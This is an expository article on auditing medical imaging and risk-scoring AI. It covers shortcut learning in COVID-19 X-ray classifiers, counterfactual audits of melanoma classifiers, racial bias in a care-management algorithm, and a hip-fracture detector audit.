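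The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The gap probably arose because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so the network could raise its score by recognizing the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would alone have given an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that ranking doesn't help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two.

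They then varied the imbalance in pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same share of pneumonia cases, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the held-out AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so its figures are imprecise, but the experiment shows that mixing hospitals can improve a test score while making the model worse.

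None of this needed an explainability tool. Zech and colleagues used heat maps for the narrower question of how a network could tell the hospitals apart. The maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

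### Sick patients from one source, healthy ones from another

Most patients at Mount Sinai did not have pneumonia, so a model could not reliably diagnose it by recognizing the hospital. In COVID-19 datasets, however, the source of an image usually revealed its label. Few hospitals had released images of infected patients, so researchers collected positive images wherever they could and took negative ones from older archives.

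DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset. The positives were 408 X-rays from 262 patients, gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the negatives were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center. Anything that differed consistently between the sources predicted the disease perfectly, including the lettering on the left and right markers, the cropping, and the arrows that scientists draw on figures. Training rewards right answers regardless of how the network gets them, and a printed letter is easier to detect than a faint haze in the lungs.

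DeGrave and colleagues describe this as near "worst-case confounding". One common remedy is to train a network to ignore where an image came from, but here that would also stop it from distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones.

People could have noticed some of these problems by inspecting the data. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (Harkness, Hall and colleagues, 2021) examined COVIDx, a popular public collection that combined several archives. One archive's COVID-19 images consistently contained disc-shaped markers. Nearly all the children in the collection were in the group with other kinds of pneumonia, so a network could learn to rule out COVID-19 by recognising a child's chest. Of 4,305 images labelled "pneumonia" from one source, only 264 had that label in their original archive.

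### What the external test established

Research groups had mostly published instructions for building their networks rather than the trained networks, so the Washington team built a representative network and many variants. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* puts the total in the hundreds. The audit is therefore evidence about a way of building models, and only indirectly about any particular published model.

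The networks did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained new networks on the Valencia images, which they had expected to be cleaner because the positives and negatives came from the same region. These networks also did well on held-out images and badly on images from elsewhere. The Valencia positives came from several hospitals, while the negatives came from one hospital in a different period, and the networks apparently learned to rely on those differences.

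A drop like this can have causes other than shortcuts. Images that scientists choose for publication probably show obvious disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have clear lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted Valencia patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, and it also occurred with simpler networks, which some researchers had thought less prone to shortcuts. Shortcuts were now the best explanation, but nobody yet knew which shortcuts the models used.

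Harkness and colleagues got similar results when they trained three published network designs on COVIDx and tested them on other public images and on images from hospitals in Leeds. The networks classified each image as COVID-19, other pneumonia or no pneumonia, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| Network | Accuracy on held-out COVIDx images | On other public images | On Leeds hospital images |
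|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |

Shortcuts may not explain all of this drop, since the mislabelled pneumonia class meant that the networks had learned a somewhat different task from the one in Leeds. The external test alone was still enough to reject all three, because a network that does about as well as guessing is useless to a buyer whatever the reason.

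### What the heat maps and altered images added

DeGrave and colleagues made their heat maps by comparing each X-ray with many reference images and averaging the results, so that the maps didn't depend on one arbitrary reference. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the left and right markers, or arrows and notes found only in the images from publications. Others highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, where radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19. In the map for one positive X-ray, the bottom corners were the brightest areas.

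A heat map can't show what a network responds to at the edge of a picture, so the team trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives, and positives into negatives. In a GAN, one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The team also required that converting an image and then converting it back restore the original, which discouraged needless changes.

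The GAN made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. It also frequently added or removed markers and annotations, and it changed the brightness of the image borders, probably because patients in the two groups stood differently or the X-ray beam came from a different side. But the GAN had learned from the two groups of images, not from the audited networks, so its changes showed which shortcuts were available but not which ones a network used. The audited networks reliably switched to the opposite diagnosis when the team gave them the altered images, so the GAN had changed most of what they relied on. But because it changed lungs and markers together, the test still couldn't show whether the networks relied on signs of disease or on shortcuts.

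In their most convincing step, which was much simpler, DeGrave and colleagues swapped only the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They measured the effect in log odds, a scale on which each added point multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.7.

| Change to the image | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds |
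|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | divided by about 280 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | multiplied by about a million |
| Negative image has its shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 700 |

The marker alone could raise a patient's predicted chance of COVID-19 from one in a million to about even. None of the random patches lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and the reported p-value implies that only about four in 1,000 raised the negative image's score more. These figures come from individual images, so they show that a marker could greatly change the networks' output, but not how often it decided the diagnosis. The team also tried moving the shoulders, because the heat maps had highlighted them at the upper border, where positive images tended to show them.

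The external test showed that the networks failed. The heat maps and the GAN narrowed the possible reasons to a short list, and the swaps confirmed two of them. Someone who had only the external result could have rejected the networks, but wouldn't have known what to fix. The swaps need only black-box access, so an outside auditor who guessed what to swap could have run them without heat maps.

### When an external test would have missed the fault

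The Valencia images were a flawed external test because their positives and negatives also came from separate archives. Their markers differed in style from those in the training data, so networks that relied on marker style did badly. But patient positioning differed between positives and negatives in much the same way in both datasets, so a network that relied on high shoulders would have scored higher on the Valencia images because of positioning rather than signs of disease.

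DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that an external test alone may not be enough. They showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as the original ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it to pass the external test. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. That seems likely, since half of the performance disappeared in Valencia and some of the rest came from positioning, but they did not measure the share directly.

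An external test can also be designed to expose this fault. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, trained four networks on positives from COVIDx and negatives from Valencia. The networks caught 84% to 94% of the positives in held-out images, but only 4% to 8% when the researchers reversed the sources and tested on positives from Valencia and negatives from COVIDx. The networks were sorting images by archive, and a reviewer can see this from the test results without an explainability tool. However, the reviewer must already suspect the archives, which is possible when somebody has documented where the images came from.

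Dhont and colleagues also made heat maps, which often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including places where text can appear. But when they blacked out everything except the lungs and retrained the networks, the results hardly changed. They attribute the remaining bias to overall differences in contrast and noise. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this explanation. It identified shortcuts in the sharpness and contrast of the COVIDx images but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The heat maps may still have been right about the original networks, since a retrained network can rely on contrast when the text is gone. But a developer who only deleted the text would not have fixed the problem.

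An explainability method had already made a flawed model look sound. According to Dhont and colleagues, COVID-Net's developers had used such a method, and it indicated that the network often used relevant parts of the X-ray. But when Dhont and colleagues tested the developers' trained network, it detected 77% of the positive cases in COVIDx and 41% of those in the Valencia data. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems "only become clear once you look at many images." Harkness and colleagues had clinicians review 500 heat maps, which tended to highlight bones and soft tissue instead of the lungs.

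DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their results support requiring an audit for shortcuts, but COVID-Net would have satisfied a rule that only required developers to provide explanations. DeGrave thought that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, although several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, perhaps only for research. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, a review in the same journal, concluded that none of the COVID-19 imaging models it covered was of potential clinical use.

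### Audits of newer imaging models

Many newer models detect a dozen or more conditions at once, which allows another kind of shortcut. Sick patients often have several conditions, so a network can raise its score for one disease because it detects another. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested four existing models for this shortcut, using a generative tool that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real, normal X-ray. Auditors have also used altered images to test skin-lesion classifiers.

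Adding one disease changed the models' scores for all the others. Ark+, a large general-purpose model for chest X-rays, was the least affected of the four overall, but an added lung mass still raised its scores for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentiles. Some of these increases may have been correct, because the editing tool sometimes added conditions that hadn't been requested. Cooke and colleagues report an enlarged heart in 92% of the images where they had asked only for fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of images for each of the other conditions. They also acknowledge that the edits may contain changes too subtle for people to see. However, when they trained a model on edited images alongside real ones, its AUC on images from other hospitals improved for five of six conditions, which suggests that the tool had exposed a real weakness. The new model tended to overcorrect, scoring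 a disease too low when another was present.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, can ignore the image altogether. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems with publicly available parameters on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Two of the eight received only the text of the question, as a control. One of these scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that had the X-ray, which scored 47.9% and 46.6%. The same text-only system scored 91.8% on a set of questions where the right answer was always yes.

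Lotfinia and colleagues then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. If only one of the two patients had the disease in question, a correct answer should change. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered yes every time. Four systems did use the image, but still kept about half of their originally correct answers after the swap. A more recent study, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), applies a similar test by deleting the signs of disease.

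Lotfinia and colleagues prefer swaps to heat maps because a swap tests whether the model's answer depends on the image, while a heat map describes where the model attends. Swaps also take little effort, need only black-box access, and give a reviewer an error rate instead of a picture to interpret. But they detect only the kinds of dependence that somebody thought to test. A system that changed its answer correctly after every swap could still be relying on a marker, if the markers in the replacement images happened to match the disease.

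## Skin-lesion classifiers audited with altered images and dermatologists

Surgeons sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that compared a certified skin cancer classifier's outputs before and after someone applied this kind of ink. The ink raised melanoma scores, and the share of harmless lesions that the classifier correctly cleared fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. However, researchers would run this test only if they already suspected that the ink affected the classifier.

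DeGrave, who was first author on the COVID-19 audit, worked with another team on a way to find such features without guessing them in advance. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used an AI model to alter photographs of skin lesions until a classifier changed its answer, and asked dermatologists what was different. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* describes the audit. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

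### Getting hold of the classifiers

The team audited five classifiers on telling melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. DeepDerm reproduces a famous academic model whose developers reported that it performed as well as dermatologists. ModelDerm 2018 is an academic model, and a later version of it has European approval for use by the general public. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are phone apps that anyone could download for free. SIIM-ISIC is based on the winner of a 2020 competition, which combined 90 networks and ran each on eight versions of every image. That was too slow to audit, so the team retrained a smaller version with three networks.

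The method needs white-box access, because training the image generator requires calculating how each pixel affects the classifier's score. The parameters of DeepDerm and ModelDerm 2018 were public. The two apps contain their networks in their installation files, so the auditors unpacked these and rebuilt the networks in their own software. On 1,000 test images, the rebuilt Scanoma network's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the original's.

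Developers of other prominent models refused to share their parameters. ModelDerm's developers withheld the latest version because they planned to commercialise it. The audit therefore covers two consumer apps but not the model with European approval. A regulator might be able to demand the parameters, but independent researchers can't. They also can't extract the parameters from a file if the company runs the model on its own servers.

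Before using any explainability tool, the team tested the classifiers on three collections of images. All five did poorly on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, the only collection that certainly didn't overlap with their training data. The photographs included many patients with dark skin and some rare conditions. They were probably harder than average, since a biopsy had confirmed every diagnosis and doctors tend to biopsy lesions they are unsure about. Still, a reviewer could have rejected the classifiers, or at least asked for better evidence, on these results alone. The rest of the audit examined what the classifiers were responding to.

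### From one photograph to a list of features

Researchers call images altered in this way counterfactual images. Unlike in the COVID-19 audit, the team trained a separate generator for each classifier and made the classifier's score part of the training. The audit had six steps:

1. The generator receives a photograph and a target score, such as 0.05 for "almost certainly benign" or 0.95 for "almost certainly malignant".
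2. Training rewards the generator if the classifier gives the new image the target score, if a second network can't tell the new image from a real photograph, and if changing the image back roughly restores the original.
3. The trained generator makes a benign and a malignant version of each photograph. The auditors compare these with each other and not with the original, so that a blur or tint that the generator adds to every image won't mislead them.
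4. The auditors discard a pair if the classifier does not put the two versions on opposite sides of its threshold, or if a dermatologist sees obvious artefacts.
5. Two dermatologists separately judge which image looks more like melanoma and list the differences. They don't know which classifier the pair came from, or which version it scored as malignant.
6. The auditors count how often the dermatologists noted each difference, and in which direction.

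Each dermatologist described the first 100 pairs in free text. The team then grouped these descriptions into a standard list, which the dermatologists could still add to. A fixed list would have limited the audit to features that somebody had expected.

For each classifier, the score of a feature is a simple proportion:

share = (readings that note the feature in a given direction) / (all readings)

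The team counted a feature as a sign of malignancy if the share of readings linking it to the malignant version was more than twice the share linking it to the benign version. Suppose two dermatologists each read 100 pairs, making 200 readings. If they note more hair in the malignant version in 60 readings (30%) and more in the benign version in 20 (10%), hair counts as a sign of malignancy for this classifier. If the counts were 60 and 40, hair would not count as a sign of either malignancy or benignity.

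DeGrave (2024) gives the scores for one real pair in the doctoral thesis *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*. Scanoma gave the original photograph 0.82, well above its threshold of 0.50. The benign version scored 0.08 and the malignant version 0.94. In the benign version, the lesion was lighter and more even in colour, and the skin around it had fewer brown spots. A dermatologist would find the lighter, more even colour reassuring, since dark and uneven pigment is a warning sign. The spots are harder to judge. All the changes together moved the score by 0.86, but the pair does not show how much the spots contributed. To find out, an auditor would have to remove the spots without changing the lesion, which the available editing tools could not do reliably.

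The team had also tried three kinds of heat map, including one based on SHAP. They learned only that a classifier might be using the lesion, and the three methods were not always consistent even on that. Heat maps suit this task poorly because a lesion's colour, texture and pattern all occupy the same pixels.

### Features that the classifiers used

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The malignant version was usually darker, which agrees with medical practice. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument held to the skin. ModelDerm had trained only on ordinary photographs, and dark pigment in dermoscopic images tended to shift its predictions toward harmless.

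The table lists the other differences the dermatologists noted most often in dermoscopic images. An atypical pigment network is an irregular mesh of brown lines, and a blue-white veil is a hazy patch over part of the lesion. Dermatologists look for both when they suspect melanoma.

| Classifier | Most common lesion features after darker pigment | Most common background features |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Atypical pigment network, number of colours | Pinker skin, visible small blood vessels |
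| ModelDerm 2018 | Redness, number of colours | Skin grooves, hair |
| Scanoma | Atypical pigment network, number of colours | Skin grooves, pinker skin |
| SSCD | Atypical pigment network, patchiness | Pinker skin, brown spots |
| SIIM-ISIC | Blue-white veil, redness | Pinker skin, redness |

The classifiers differed most in how they used the background. A pinker image lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score and raised Scanoma's. Brown spots on the surrounding skin also went with higher melanoma scores for some classifiers and lower scores for others. In ordinary photographs, darker background skin was the second most common difference overall, and it was consistently associated with a malignant score.

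Some of these features may carry real information. Brown spots can come from sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, and DeGrave cites a later study in which melanomas had sun-damaged skin around them more often than harmless moles did. Hair and skin grooves give clues about where on the body a lesion is. But Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist on the team, described a classifier's link between hairiness and melanoma on the website of Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, as an incorrect association that developers could fix once they knew about it. The effect of an overall pink tint, which probably comes from the lighting or the camera, is hard to justify medically.

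When asked which version of an image looked more like melanoma, the dermatologists agreed with Scanoma more than with any other classifier. But other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma, so a reviewer who ranked the products by how sensible their reasons looked would have wrongly put Scanoma first.

### Checking the method and the findings

If the generator changed features that the classifier ignores, auditors would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses them. To test for this, DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on images without dots, so it was unlikely to depend on them. They then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The original version of their technique, which other researchers published in 2020, still added or removed the dot when it altered an image.

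The problem came from the second network, which judges realism. In the original technique, it compared each altered image with real images that had received a similar score, which rewarded the generator for copying anything common among them. The team changed it to compare altered images with real images of every kind, and the new generator did not alter the dot. This is good evidence that they fixed the problem they had identified. But they tested only one artificial mark and one classifier, and the generator might still copy a feature that is harder to separate from the lesion.

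The team also checked one finding on real images. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their collection by a visible but plausible amount and reran the classifiers. The scores moved in the directions expected from the altered images. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the dermatologists had noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs. How often a feature appears in the altered images is therefore a poor measure of how strongly it affects the classifier.

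Colour was the only doubtful feature that DeGrave and colleagues confirmed in this way, because they could not edit hair, grooves or spots one at a time. A reviewer should therefore give the colour finding much more weight than the others. It also matters in practice, because a clinic with different lamps or cameras might get different diagnoses. The reviewer could ask the developer for error rates under several kinds of lighting, or repeat the colour-shift test, which needs only black-box access.

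The darker background skin was harder to explain. The classifiers might respond to a patient's skin tone, or to the lighting or the camera's exposure, and the generator could have mixed these together. DeGrave later changed the brightness of the photographs in three ways, and the conclusions depended heavily on the method. Either explanation would be a concern, because cameras often render dark skin poorly. But it matters most to patients whether the classifiers make more mistakes on dark skin, and an ordinary test can show this. An earlier study had already found that dermatology classifiers do.

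### How far experts agree, and what an audit costs

The two dermatologists co-wrote the study and had six years of experience each. They usually agreed on whether a feature differed and in which direction, but not on how often. DeGrave therefore warns against reading much into small differences between the percentages. A specialist in dermoscopy might have focused on other features, and another team might have grouped the descriptions differently. People may also miss a pattern or have no word for it. For example, AI models can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find very difficult.

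The audit can also miss features that influence the classifiers. The generators probably rarely change a lesion's size or shape, because similar models struggle with large geometric changes. The altered images show little about features that seldom appear in the photographs, such as stitches, and nothing about whether two features matter more in combination. The team kept a photograph only if all five generators had altered it convincingly, so the findings may not hold for photographs that were harder to alter.

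The dermatologists needed about 30 minutes for every 20 pairs. Each of the five classifiers was tested on 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs, which made 960 pairs in total, or about 24 hours of reading for each dermatologist, in addition to the initial screening. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. That is too much work for a doctor who wants to check a single diagnosis, but much less than a trial at several hospitals requires. DeGrave and colleagues suggest that developers use the method to find problems before they pay for such a trial. The method also doesn't need an enormous data set, since 889 ordinary photographs were enough to train a generator.

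### MONET and later audits

In 2024, Kim and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, published MONET, a model that connects images of skin with medical language. According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, it was trained on 105,550 pairs of images and text from medical papers and textbooks. MONET learned to represent an image and its description with similar numbers, so it can score how well any photograph matches a phrase such as "hair" or "blue-white veil".

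An auditor can use these scores to sort thousands of real photographs by features that no hospital recorded, and compare a classifier's error rates across the groups. This needs only black-box access and avoids the artefacts of generated images. But somebody first has to think of a phrase that describes the feature. The comparison also can't show that a feature such as hair caused the errors, because photographs of hairy skin may differ in other ways, such as the part of the body they show.

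Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe another counterfactual method, from Google, in which experts from several disciplines interpret the changes to the images. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) objects to using generative models because it can be hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier or what the generator learned about normal images. It instead searches without a generator for an image close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class, even if a more realistic one exists. This gives a more direct view of the classifier, but DeGrave and colleagues insisted on realism because a dermatologist can describe a change in medical terms only if it looks like something that happens to skin.

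Rahman and colleagues did the most to test whether this kind of audit gives the right answer. They replaced the dermatologists' descriptions with a fixed list of seven features from a melanoma checklist. Their generator had a control for each feature, which they turned from 0 to 1 while recording the classifier's score. They then applied the audit to classifiers they had trained to detect a single feature, so they knew what the audit should find.

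The first attempt failed the team's own criterion. The audit did not identify the blue-white veil as the target of a classifier meant to detect it. That classifier's training images differed more in blood vessels and pigment network than in the veil. The team then built new training sets from pairs of images that differed in one feature and were closely matched on the others. With these sets, the audit found the right feature in all 16 classifiers, which covered four of the seven features. It also did so in all 12 classifiers trained on labels from a second model. These classifiers covered three features. An older method that looks for concepts in a network's internal numbers found the right feature in 11 of the first 16 classifiers.

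They also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled diagnoses, so these classifiers could not learn what melanoma looks like. Eleven of them still responded more to the pigment control than to the other three reliable controls. Real melanoma classifiers responded about four times as strongly, after adjusting for how widely each classifier's scores varied. In 15 classifiers trained on one large collection, turning the pigment control all the way up raised the predicted log odds of melanoma by 3.12 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 23.

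This supports the 2023 finding that classifiers rely on pigment, although no dermatologist examined the images and the pigment control also changed other features. It also points to a limitation of the earlier audit, which had no comparison with classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses. Dermatologists might have noted darker pigment in many pairs even for a classifier that had learned nothing about melanoma, so a reviewer can't tell how much of the count reflects what the classifier learned.

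## Faults found without explainability tools: a patient-risk algorithm and a hip-fracture detector

In the audits of X-ray and skin-lesion models, researchers looked for suspicious features and then tried to find out whether they mattered. An auditor can also start with what happened to the patients. Two well-known medical audits did this and found faults without relying on post-hoc explanations. One uncovered a racial bias in who received extra care, and the other found that a fracture detector more accurate than radiologists would have been unusable at a second hospital.

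### Equal scores, unequal health

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so commercial software gives every patient a risk score to help select those who need them most. By industry estimates, health systems apply such software to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes an audit of one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

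The team linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to their medical records. If the scores were fair, Black and white patients with the same score should have been equally ill on average:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

Here R is the risk score, H is a measure of health in the year the score was meant to predict, and E is the average. The two sides were not equal. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same scores, so the gap did not depend only on which diagnoses doctors had recorded.

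Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Anyone with the scores, the health records and the patients' race could have done this comparison without knowing how the algorithm worked. Looking for race among the inputs would not have helped, because the developer had left it out.

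### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

To explain the gap, the team looked at what the developer had trained the algorithm to predict, which was each patient's medical costs in the following year. This seems a reasonable stand-in for need because sicker people usually cost more. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an algorithm that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to a clinic, discrimination and mistrust of the health system.

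The algorithm looked fair when judged by costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. A regulator who accepted the developer's choice of cost as the target would have found little wrong, even with results broken down by race. The audit found the fault because the researchers tested the scores against a different outcome.

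SHAP would probably not have exposed the problem either. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes, but only the first can take time off work to see specialists. The second patient's care costs less, and that patient gets a lower score. SHAP might correctly show that diabetes raised the second patient's score and the lack of specialist visits lowered it. A doctor could find that reasonable, since healthy people rarely see specialists. SHAP would attribute nothing to race because race isn't an input, which an auditor might find reassuring. Feature attribution cannot show whether the score measures what the hospital cares about. An auditor might have become suspicious if SHAP had attributed a very large share of the score to past spending, but it would have been quicker to ask the developer what the score predicted.

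The health data revealed a fault in the algorithm, but Obermeyer and colleagues still needed to know the algorithm's design to explain that fault. They had its inputs, outputs and training target, which outside researchers rarely get, and they write that without such access people can only guess at the mechanism. This counts against the view that a reviewer needs only test results. However, the reviewers here needed a description of the design, not a post-hoc explanation of individual scores.

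### Choosing another target

The team then trained three new models, changing only the target. The table shows the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
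| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model flagged, but made it somewhat worse at finding the most expensive patients. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the programme's purpose, and auditors can't settle that question with an explainability tool.

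Doctors who reviewed the algorithm's output corrected only a little of the bias, perhaps because each doctor saw only a few of the patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9%.

After the analysis, the team contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm's target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Ziad Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that developers should do "a basic set of audits" before a product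 reaches a patient.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Obermeyer and colleagues had a specific suspicion to test, but an auditor who doesn't know what might be wrong needs a more general procedure. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) adapt one from an earlier framework for AI in general. They want auditors to look for the worst mistake a system could make instead of its best performance.

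The auditor first writes down what the system is for and what it should improve, then maps the risks with an engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis. This involves going through the clinical process step by step, listing what could go wrong at each step, and ranking the risks. In Liu and colleagues' example, an audit of a hip-fracture detector, the auditors scored each risk from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency. A 4 meant possible injury or death for severity, and several times a day for frequency. Such rankings often also include how easily staff would notice the failure, but the auditors left this out because most of the failures would be hard to notice. Liu and colleagues stress that the combined score is meant for deciding which risks to examine first, not for measuring safety.

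After collecting the data and documents, the auditor runs three kinds of test:

- In error analysis, an expert looks at every mistake and tries to find a pattern.
- Subgroup tests compare performance across kinds of patient, such as age groups, and across kinds of case, such as fracture types. The auditor often has to label the cases first.
- Adversarial tests, or stress tests, use difficult or altered inputs to provoke failures. Liu and colleagues cite the swapped markers and shoulders from the COVID-19 audit as an example.

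Finally, the auditor decides what to do about the results. A developer can retrain the model or move its threshold. A hospital can add human checks, stop using the model for some patients, or withdraw it.

Liu and colleagues treat heat maps and feature scores as part of error analysis. They consider them too weak to assess risk on their own, but potentially very useful for exploring errors. They also say black-box access provides most of the benefit of access to the model itself.

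### A detector that beat the radiologists

The detector is a neural network trained on 45,786 X-ray images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, tested it on 200 hips with fractures and 200 without. Its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. The radiologists could ask for further imaging, but the researchers counted such answers as "no fracture", which put the radiologists at some disadvantage. When the researchers instead counted requests prompted by a likely fracture as "fracture", the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

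The first serious problem appeared in an external test on 81 images from Stanford University's hospital, 40 of them with fractures. The team used the same threshold as in Adelaide, 0.62, to turn the network's score into a diagnosis.

| | Adelaide, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Fractures detected | 95.5% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
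| Hips without a fracture correctly cleared | 99.5% | 100% | 87.8% |

The AUC hardly changed because it depends only on how the network ranks patients. The network still ranked most Stanford fractures above the unbroken hips, but many of the fractures' scores had fallen below 0.62. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that missing a quarter of the fractures would have made the detector clinically unusable at Stanford. With only 40 fractures, the sensitivity estimate is imprecise, but even the upper end of its plausible range, about 86%, is well below the sensitivity in Adelaide.

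After seeing the results, the team chose a much lower threshold, which restored the detection rate but produced more false alarms. In 1,000 hip images with Adelaide's fracture rate of 14%, the lower threshold would produce about 105 false alarms. A hospital would need its own labelled images to choose a threshold, and might have to check it again later. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, has an appendix on the effects of updating a scanner or the AI software.

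A heat map is unlikely to have revealed this fault, because the map for a fracture in the Stanford data could look sensible even if the model's score fell just below the threshold.

### Ten errors and six unusual hips

The planned subgroup tests in Adelaide showed nothing alarming. The network did slightly worse on patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. Subtle fractures were the only group in which the network's AUC was lower than the radiologists' (0.964 against 0.982), and there were only nine such fractures.

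Then a radiologist looked at all ten errors and noticed that several of the hips had abnormal bones. The team searched all 400 images for such hips and found six with severe deformities or signs of Paget's disease, which disturbs the normal renewal of bone. The network had got three of the six wrong, including its only false alarm. Its error rate was 50% for these hips and 2.5% overall.

Six hips are too few to establish the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The radiologist also defined the group after seeing the errors, which makes a chance pattern more likely. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept this, and say their aim was to discover possible problems, not prove them. They could have checked more cases without collecting new X-rays, because the 400 images came from a set of 4,577. If abnormal bones were equally common in the remaining images, those would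 include about 60 more such hips. If the problem is real, the developer could exclude these patients from the product's intended use, or a hospital could send their X-rays straight to a radiologist.

In another strange error, the network missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would easily see. The subgroup results did not reveal it, as the AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. A model with perfect summary figures can still miss an obvious fracture, and the patient may be sent home.

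### What the heat maps added

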